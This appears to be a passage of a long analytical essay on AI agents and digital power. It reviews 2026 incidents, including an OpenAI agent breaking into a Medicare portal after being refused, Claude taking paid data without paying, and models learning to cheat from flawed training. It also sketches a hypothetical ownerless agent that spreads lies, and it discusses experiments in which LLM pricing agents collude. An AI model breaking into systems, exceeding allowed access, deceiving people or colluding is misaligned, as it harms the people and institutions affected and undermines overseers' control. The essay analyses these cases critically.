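Nearly all this evidence comes from the developers, who would rather report an overeager agent than a scheming one. The model that stopped halfway is still good evidence, since it's hard to see why a model with a hidden plan would have stopped. But the finding covers only these incidents, not every model. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns about its tendency to deceive users on purpose.

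### Who gained from the Medicare breach

The four roles come out differently for the exercise that OpenAI set and for the break-in.

| Role | Research exercise | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Author | OpenAI's staff | The agent, since no human proposed it |
| Controller | OpenAI | OpenAI, which could have stopped the agent but didn't know; Services Australia, which could have closed the portal |
| Beneficiary | OpenAI, if it learned about its models or improved them | Nobody obvious |
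| People acted on | Hardly anyone | Officials who had to investigate and secure the portal |

OpenAI might have gained a little if the extra files had helped the agent give a better answer. But customers are unlikely to want a model that breaks into websites that refuse it something, so a run that rewarded this would have made the product worse. By September the company had certainly lost more than it could have gained.

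Others gained more from the break-in. Information Age notes that it gave the Australian government "more fuel" for the AI safety law it plans for 2027, and computer security companies may have found new customers. But they had no part in the break-in, so their gains don't explain why it happened.

Zuboff's theory is strongest in explaining what was wrong with the breach. Services Australia had decided what to publish, and the agent, as Albanese put it, "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". In Zuboff's terms, the agent overrode a decision right. Google's inventors had similarly treated their users' reluctance to disclose information as an obstacle in 2003. But nobody used the Australian files to make and sell predictions about Australians, so the breach involved no market in future behaviour. Her later view that AI is a continued expansion of surveillance capitalism would therefore have to rest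 on OpenAI's business as a whole.

Couldry and Mejias could point out that an American company's software copied a public body's records about an entire population, as if whatever it could reach was there for the taking. They find the same attitude in the doctrine of *terra nullius*. Their 2024 definition fits less well, since it requires an attempt to seize resources for the benefit of elites. Here the agent made the attempt, and it was looking for a statistic. If the statistic counts as being for OpenAI, the elite's benefit was one answer in a vast number of exercises, and OpenAI would rather have gone without it than have the agent get it this way.

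Marxists would focus on the training exercises rather than the breach. Developers competing to produce the most capable agent have to train on enormous numbers of tasks or risk falling behind. This plausibly explains why the agent was running in June, but not why it broke into a website that refused it instead of giving up.

The theories of rent barely apply to the Medicare portal, but they apply in reverse to one of Anthropic's cases. Claude accessed data without paying the required fee, so the data's owner lost a payment and Anthropic got for free what it would otherwise have had to buy. Anthropic therefore gained at most the amount of the fee from something it didn't want. Varoufakis's picture of owners who command through their machines fits this case badly, because Anthropic apologised for what Claude had taken from another owner.

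By Pettit's standard, OpenAI didn't dominate anyone through the break-in, because the company was unaware of it in June. If the company had changed nothing after finding out, McKeown would blame it for the next breach.

### Profitable risks and the word "rogue"

A critic can accept all of this and still think a single break-in is the wrong thing to examine, because a company that loses from an incident may still gain from the policy that made it likely.

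Suppose a developer earns an extra $50 million by training its agents now instead of spending a month on checks. Without the checks, there is a 10 per cent chance of an incident that costs the developer $300 million and other people $400 million. The developer's expected loss is $30 million, so it skips the checks and expects to be $20 million better off. The combined expected loss for everyone is $70 million, which exceeds the $50 million gain, so the decision is bad overall. If the incident happens, the developer ends up $250 million worse off and can truthfully say that it never wanted this. Similarly, an airline that overbooks its flights can profit over the year while losing money on the evenings when it has to put passengers in hotels.

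Some evidence suggests that developers took such risks. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training exercises faster than its systems could vet them. That April it froze changes to the exercises for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. Both companies also restricted live internet access after the incidents, and OpenAI gave its research agents stored copies of webpages instead. They could presumably have done so earlier, with some loss of speed or realism.

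Competition makes it harder for one company to slow down alone. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the whole industry to pace itself. The owner of Adler, the grocery delivery company, would have wanted the same for the tracking of drivers. But Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, so competition evidently left it some choice.

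The critic's second point is that saying an AI agent hacked a portal leaves out the company that developed the agent. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) uses the term "rogue AI" in its headline, and OpenAI described the Medicare breach as part of "an emerging global challenge", which makes one company's failure sound like everybody's problem. Mejias's complaint about officials who say that the AI made the decision could also apply to developers.

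People in 2026 don't seem to have been very distracted. Forlini stresses that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two critical incidents until months later. The Philadelphia police addressed their demands to technology companies. Information Age reports that Albanese raised OpenAI's delay with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and that several Australian AI experts wanted the company prosecuted. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded".

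"Rogue" is also a poor word because it suggests an agent with plans of its own. The Medicare agent seems to have pursued OpenAI's task by means OpenAI had not intended. That description gives the company less of an excuse than "rogue" does, because its staff set the task and put the agent on the internet.

The critics' defence explains why companies run such risks, but not what the agents do. OpenAI had a commercial reason to have an agent research medical spending, but an agent that reported that it could not get some of the figures would have served the company better. In Anthropic's experiment with flawed exercises, only the training changed, and the model's conduct changed with it even though the company's interest in profit stayed the same.

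In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute was not trying to make money from the model, though Anthropic, which trained it, was.

Critics could still argue that commercial haste produced the flawed exercises, which taught models to cheat. This is plausible, and Anthropic's own account supports part of it. But it only gives us reason to expect accidents, not a way to predict which ones will happen. If a haulage company skips brake inspections to save money, it is to blame when a lorry crashes, but nobody could have learned from its accounts where the lorry would crash. Predicting what an agent will do when a website refuses it requires studying how its developer trained it and what it does in tests.

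### An agent with money and no owner

The agents of 2026 belonged to large companies, which could switch them off once they discovered the behavior. An agent that supports itself and has no owner is a harder case.

Suppose a small company runs an agent that translates documents and pays for its own servers out of the fees. The company goes bankrupt, the liquidator overlooks the agent's account, and the agent keeps working. After three years it has $2 million. (In many countries ownerless property passes to the state, but officials would first have to know that it exists.) The agent's goal is to translate as many documents as possible, so it spends the money on spreading false stories that human translators leak their clients' secrets. Translators lose work, and their clients believe something untrue.

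No shareholder receives a dividend from this, and no elite or cloudalist directs it. The customers get their translations and the server company collects its fees, but both could have found similar terms elsewhere. The translators still have a complaint about the lies. They would have to take it to the server company, which can turn the agent off.

The server company may not want to turn the agent away, since it pays its bills on time and, with $2 million, can offer more than the market price. A publicist might take its money for placing the stories without asking who the client is. The agent's power then has human beneficiaries again, but they benefit because the agent already has money to spend. They didn't build it or set its aim, and it would look for other suppliers if they refused. A critic who traced the agent's payments would find these people and might mistake them for the ones in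 charge.

In the usual explanation, such as Zuboff's history of Google, investors want a return and a powerful system is the result. Here a system with money comes first, and people who profit from it gather around it later. None of the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported on was close to this position.

### Influence that nobody takes

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI agent acts against its developers' wishes. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and protest, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and until recently people made all of a culture's songs and stories. If AI systems do most of this better and more cheaply, institutions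 will need people less, and votes and protests will put less pressure on them.

If a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work, a long strike that halved those taxes would cost it $40 billion. If, decades later, human work brings in only $10 billion and automated companies pay the other $90 billion, the same strike would cost $5 billion. People may have the same votes as before and larger pensions, but a minister would have much more reason to worry about the automated companies leaving. Zuboff made a related point about General Motors, but Kulveit and colleagues apply their argument to the state and to culture as well.

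The losses can also reinforce one another. Companies that bring in most of the revenue have more influence over the law and can press for rules that make it easier to replace people. If AI systems also produce most of what voters read and watch, voters may be less likely to object.

None of this requires planning by people or AI systems. A minister who automates the tax office saves public money, and a citizen who prefers the faster office is being sensible. Every AI agent could do exactly what its owner asked, so this argument is quite different from a worry about break-ins.

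Asking who gains would be misleading here, because nearly everyone might gain for a long time. Young's theory of structural injustice fits this case better than most theories because it doesn't require a wrongdoer. But Sandy, the victim in her example, is visibly worse off, and in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no such victim for years.

An obvious objection is that people would notice and use the votes and property they still have to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, as Birch's owner did. This is convincing for companies with thin profits but weaker for states, which can make rules for every company in their territory and sometimes agree on rules with one another. The argument also assumes that AI will become the better and cheaper choice for almost everything people do for institutions, including work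 that many might prefer a human to do.

The aftermath of the Medicare breach is some evidence that governments still have influence. OpenAI apologised publicly within days of Albanese's announcement, and Kwon soon answered questions in the Australian parliament. The company had reasons to stay on good terms with Australia, including its customers there and the laws the government was about to write. Kulveit and colleagues would expect such reasons to weaken as companies and governments come to depend less on people, even if no agent ever broke into a government website again.

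## Whether antitrust, data rights and data trusts would constrain such agents

Critics of digital power proposed most of their remedies before the agents of 2026 existed, with companies in mind. Zuboff mainly wants bans. According to Fortune (2019), she asked governments to outlaw taking people's experiences without their knowledge or consent, which she calls theft, and to ban markets in "human futures". She has little faith in data ownership. In a passage that Collective Action in Tech quotes from her book, she says that ownership schemes, encryption and better anonymity "only acknowledge the inevitability of commercial surveillance". But she told Perrigo (2021), in *Shoshana Zuboff on Building an Internet That Lets Democracy Flourish*, that she wants people to have a right to decide what becomes data.

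Couldry and Mejias doubt that European law goes far enough, because it relies on consent and leaves data collection unchallenged. They told D'Alton that the EU's newer laws, including its AI Act, aim to make data and AI markets work more fairly, and that regulation is "unlikely ever to be enough". Varoufakis would start by legislating interoperability, which would require rival services to work together so that people can leave one without losing everything they had on it. He would then build a "digital monetary commons" and rethink property rights over data and cloud capital.

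In Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, Zuboff says the failures have been more political than technical. That is plausible for Google's search logs but less so for a model that learned to cheat from badly made training exercises, so this section examines what each kind of remedy would do to an agent.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing software is the best test of antitrust law, because economists have studied in experiments whether programs can keep prices high by themselves. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simulated firms set prices with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each price will earn in the long run. After every round the program updates its estimate for the price it has just tried:

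$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-a)\,Q(s,p) + a\,\big[\text{profit} + d \cdot \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation (the prices the firms recently charged), $p$ is the price the program tried, and $s'$ is the situation that resulted. The number $a$ sets how fast the program learns, and $d$ sets how much weight it gives to later rounds. The programs tried prices at random at first and gradually settled on those with the best estimates. They ended up charging prices above the competitive level, and they punished price cuts with price cuts of their own. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that this happened even with four firms.

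But learning took about a million rounds, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). A petrol station that changed its price every hour would need 114 years. The more advanced programs in that paper learned much faster in some runs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that businesses use Q-learning to set prices.

Language models need no such training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two competing firms its own agent built on GPT-4. Each unit cost 1 to supply, and a formula determined how many units the first firm sold:

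$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. If the firms played only one round, each would do best to charge about 1.47 when the other did too. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The formula gives these profits:

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
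|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.60 | 1.93 | 41 | 17 |

When both charge 1.93, A can gain 7 in one round by undercutting B. If B then cuts its price and both end up at 1.47, A loses 12 in every later round. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, as long as each side expects the other to retaliate.

The agents did not know the formula, but they saw the prices of the last 100 rounds and their own sales and profits, and they wrote notes for the next round. Fish and colleagues told them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or saying that the competitor was a program. The researchers ran 21 simulations of 300 rounds with each of two instructions. In one, they warned the agents against anything that would undermine profitability, and in the other they mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Both instructions led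 to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to a monopolist's.

The agents' notes help to explain this. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more than it had the first time. Agents running GPT-5.2, a much later model, also charged high prices. In another experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

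A simulated market with two sellers differs greatly from a real one, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating every high price as collusion. Still, the experiment makes Varoufakis's claim about unwitting managers more credible. A merchant could profit from ChatGPT's collusion even after asking it whether it would collude and being told firmly that it would not.

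### What the law can do about it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, forbids agreements that restrain trade, but firms may lawfully watch a rival's published prices and match them. If two merchants' agents settle on a price of 1.93, the merchants haven't agreed on anything, and it is hard to say that the agents have, since they exchanged only prices. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". That is a fair warning to companies, but it doesn't show that anyone made an agreement.

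The RealPage case was easier for prosecutors. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and a group of states sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the company private data about their leases, which it used to advise all of them. The landlords might never have spoken to one another, but each had a contract with RealPage. In November 2025 the company agreed to stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and to train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old.

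Landlords have also settled. Blackstone's LivCor reached a $7 million deal with nine states (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and Willow Bridge reached one with the Department of Justice (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). In a separate case, a federal court approved a $359,925,000 fund for renters in autumn 2026, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. The settlements therefore don't establish how little contact between competitors would count as an agreement.

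New York and California passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. New York forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines several landlords' data. California's law covers every industry and forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. A 2024 federal bill focuses on "nonpublic competitor data", according to the summary quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024). The agents in the experiment saw only prices that any shopper could see, so none of these measures clearly covers them.

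Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested what would bring the prices down. Using the instruction that had led to higher prices and a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra measured each result on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopolist's:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average price} - \text{competitive price}}{\text{monopoly price} - \text{competitive price}}$$

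Without intervention, the agents scored 0.57. A warning in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market lowered the score to 0.24. Subtracting expected damages from their profits lowered it to 0.08, although nobody had told the agents about the damages. When a third seller entered and charged random prices around the old competitive level, the score fell to −0.37, measured against new benchmarks for a market with three sellers. Each condition had only seven runs, so the exact numbers mean little.

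The damages worked because the agents wanted profit and could see it shrinking. An agent that wanted to keep copies of itself running would care about damages only if they left too little money for servers. The third seller would limit that agent too, because customers could buy elsewhere regardless of the agent's goal.

### Whether competition weakens caution

More competition might make AI developers less careful. If a developer delays a new model by a month to run extra checks, it loses a month's income from the model when it has no rivals, but may lose its customers for good when it has five. Antitrust law could also stop rivals from agreeing to slow down together, since an agreement to delay a product looks much like a cartel. Anyone who thinks commercial haste produced the flawed training exercises of 2026 has a reason to worry about breaking up the companies involved.

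The usual reply is that governments should set minimum safety standards for every developer and let them compete once they meet those standards. A developer without rivals also has no particular reason to spend its high profits on safety, and when nearly everyone uses the same few models, a fault in one affects more people.

This reply works if the standards exist. Until they do, it makes sense to distinguish between markets. Making it easy for sellers to leave Amazon would hardly affect how fast anyone trains a new model, but splitting a leading laboratory into three might.

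### Access, erasure and objection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company for a copy of their data, demand its erasure in certain circumstances, and object to some uses of it. Suppose a customer uses these rights against the company whose customer-service agent secretly keeps files on people's illnesses and debts. The company normally has a month to answer. Its staff search the databases they know about and honestly send her a list of her orders. If she asks them to delete everything, they delete the orders. If she objects to a use that the company bases on its legitimate interests, the company has to stop unless it has compelling grounds, but its staff don't know there is anything to stop. If the agent itself answers such requests, it can leave its own files out.

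The law also fits this case badly because it assigns these duties to whoever decides why and how to process the data, and nobody at the company decided on the agent's purpose. A regulator would probably still hold the company responsible, since it chose to use the agent and had a separate duty to keep personal data secure. Unlike the customer's request, a fine would give the company a reason to look for the files.

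Erasure is harder still once a model has learned from the data. Deleting the post about the leaking tent from Meta's collection leaves the model's parameters as they were. Retraining the model without the post would remove its influence completely, but the developer would have to pay for the whole training again. A cheaper method takes a training step in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta} \log P_{\theta}(\text{post})$$

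This makes the post less probable, but it doesn't restore the parameters the model would have had without the post, because every later training step started from parameters the post had already changed. It can also damage what the model learned from other people's posts in the same dialect. A developer can instead plan for erasure by splitting its data into, say, 100 parts and training a separate model on each. To remove the post, the developer then retrains only the model that learned from it. But many models trained on little data tend to do worse than one trained on all of it.

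Regulators can go further than individuals. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It also said that a regulator may order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures.

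These two kinds of erasure differ greatly in how much they constrain an agent. Removing one woman's post would protect her privacy a little but leave the campsite's agent as persuasive as before. Deleting the model would stop the agent, whatever its goals, if nobody had kept a copy, but the campsite's supplier had already downloaded one.

Couldry and Mejias discuss the legal scholar Julie Cohen's principle of "semantic discontinuity", which would limit the combining of separate data sets. An agent that could read a customer's messages but not her payments would find it harder to work out her debts. Couldry and Mejias think the principle doesn't go far enough because it doesn't limit data collection, and they point out that companies collect data in order to combine it. But as a restraint on agents, the principle has the advantage of not depending on anyone's motives.

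### Trustees for data

Most people will never send a request under the GDPR, and one person's refusal rarely matters to a company. In 2019 the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their data rights in trusts, an arrangement from English law in which a trustee manages something for other people. The trustee of a data trust would exercise the members' rights for them, for example by negotiating with a hospital or a social network over what it may do with their data.

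The trustee would owe the members undivided loyalty, so it could not take a commission from the hospital or have a stake in the network. It would have to follow the trust's terms and account for what it did, and members could take it to court. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different terms, so that people could choose one that supported medical research or one that put privacy above all, and could switch between trusts.

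A trust would have some advantages over the customer with the secret file. If 30,000 of the company's customers belonged to it, the trustee could require regular inspections of the agent's activity as a condition of sharing their data, and could afford an engineer to do them. The trustee could also withdraw all the members' data at once, but couldn't recall what the agent had already copied, and the agent could still make guesses about members from data about other people. A trustee who failed to notice the agent might make matters worse by reassuring the members.

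Pilots have so far achieved little on this scale. In 2018 and 2019 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested data trusts on food waste, the illegal wildlife trade and city data in Greenwich. Its legal advisers concluded that trust law was a poor fit, partly because data is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence's design avoids some of that difficulty by putting people's rights over their data, rather than the data itself, into the trust. From 2022 the Data Trusts Initiative, which Lawrence helped to lead, funded three more pilots. One explored whether a trust might win over patients who had refused to share the records their doctors held. The pilots produced useful designs and consultations, but none is known to have made a large technology company change its conduct.

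Zuboff, Couldry and Mejias would probably suspect that data trusts make data collection look acceptable, as they suspect of schemes that pay people for their data. The objection is weaker against data trusts because a trustee can refuse any deal, whereas payment schemes presuppose that people will sell.

### Incentives and access

Some of these measures change what an agent's owner stands to gain or lose, so they constrain the agent only if the owner can control it. Others cut off something the agent needs, such as data, computing power or money.

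| Measure | What it changes | If the owner can't control the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and damages | The owner's costs | Don't affect the running agent, but may prevent the next release |
| Ban on selling predictions | The owner's income | Makes no difference unless the agent needs the buyers |
| Interoperability | People's freedom to leave | Helps those who know that they should leave |
| Ban on using rivals' private data | What the software can read | Works if somebody else withholds the data |
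| Separating sets of data | What the software can combine | Works if the agent can't get round the barrier |
| Erasure on request | Stored data | Covers only what the company can find |
| Order to delete a model | The model | Works on copies that the authorities can find |
| Refusing servers or payments | Computing power and money | Works if suppliers know about the agent and are willing |

Parliament had a similar difficulty with the East India Company. It could command the company's directors long before anyone could command a governor-general. Measures that work through the owner are most useful before an agent is released, while the owner still has a choice. The developer that skipped a month of checks to earn an extra $50 million would have done the checks if it had to compensate other people in full, because its own expected loss would then have been $70 million.

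Measures that cut off access have their own weaknesses. An agent that is refused access may break in, as one did with the Medicare portal. The measures also depend on someone being willing to disconnect the agent, and the translation agent's server company, for example, might prefer to keep a paying customer. A law could fine such a company for failing to disconnect an agent. The fine would again be an incentive, but it would be aimed at people who can disconnect it. Such measures are also blunt, since a server company can disconnect a dissident as easily as an agent.

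### Whom agents serve and who pays

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 concern whose interests an AI agent serves. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute, argues that agents doing the work of an estate agent or a lawyer should have the same duties of loyalty as those professionals. A company could not then let its AI travel agent book a more expensive flight to earn a commission. Hubbard says that whom an agent works for is a separate question from whether AI does what humans intend. She is right, and this limits her proposal, because a company can accept a duty of loyalty in good faith and still run an agent that deceives its customers. Her recommendation that outsiders audit agents would help more in that case.

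Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want users to control their own agents, which might run on a person's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. They ask for public access to computing power and independent models, common standards that let agents work across services, and rules that stop platforms from shutting rivals out. A user could see what such an agent did and turn it off. But if a fault appeared in a million of these agents, no single company could quickly stop them all, as a platform could if it ran them on its own servers. The safety benefit of central control has to be weighed against the power it gives whoever has that control.

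Technical standards can settle whether such agents are constrained before any legislature discusses it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, recall that Google announced a redesign of its Chrome browser in 2019 that greatly weakened ad blockers without banning any. They see something similar beginning with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to other software that Anthropic released in 2024. An industry foundation now runs the protocol, and users' organisations have no formal say in it. The protocol could also carry restraints that work whatever an agent's goals, such as requiring a person's approval before a payment. Gamba and colleagues' history of email suggests a risk in leaving such restraints to companies. Spam filters got much better, but people outside the industry lost their organised means of challenging how the filters worked.

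Legislators have meanwhile been making it harder to claim that nobody is responsible for harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, including fault where the law requires it. The EU has gone further for some kinds of harm. Under a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker is liable if a defect causes injury, damages property or destroys data, even if the maker was careful.

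Neither law would do much for the campsite guest. The agent wasted her time and trust, which the directive doesn't cover, and a Californian court would ask what she had lost. The translators whom the ownerless agent slandered could expect nothing from the bankrupt company that once ran it. They might sue the server company, though it neither made nor directed the agent. Their claim would be stronger if they had warned the company about the lies and it had kept taking the agent's money.
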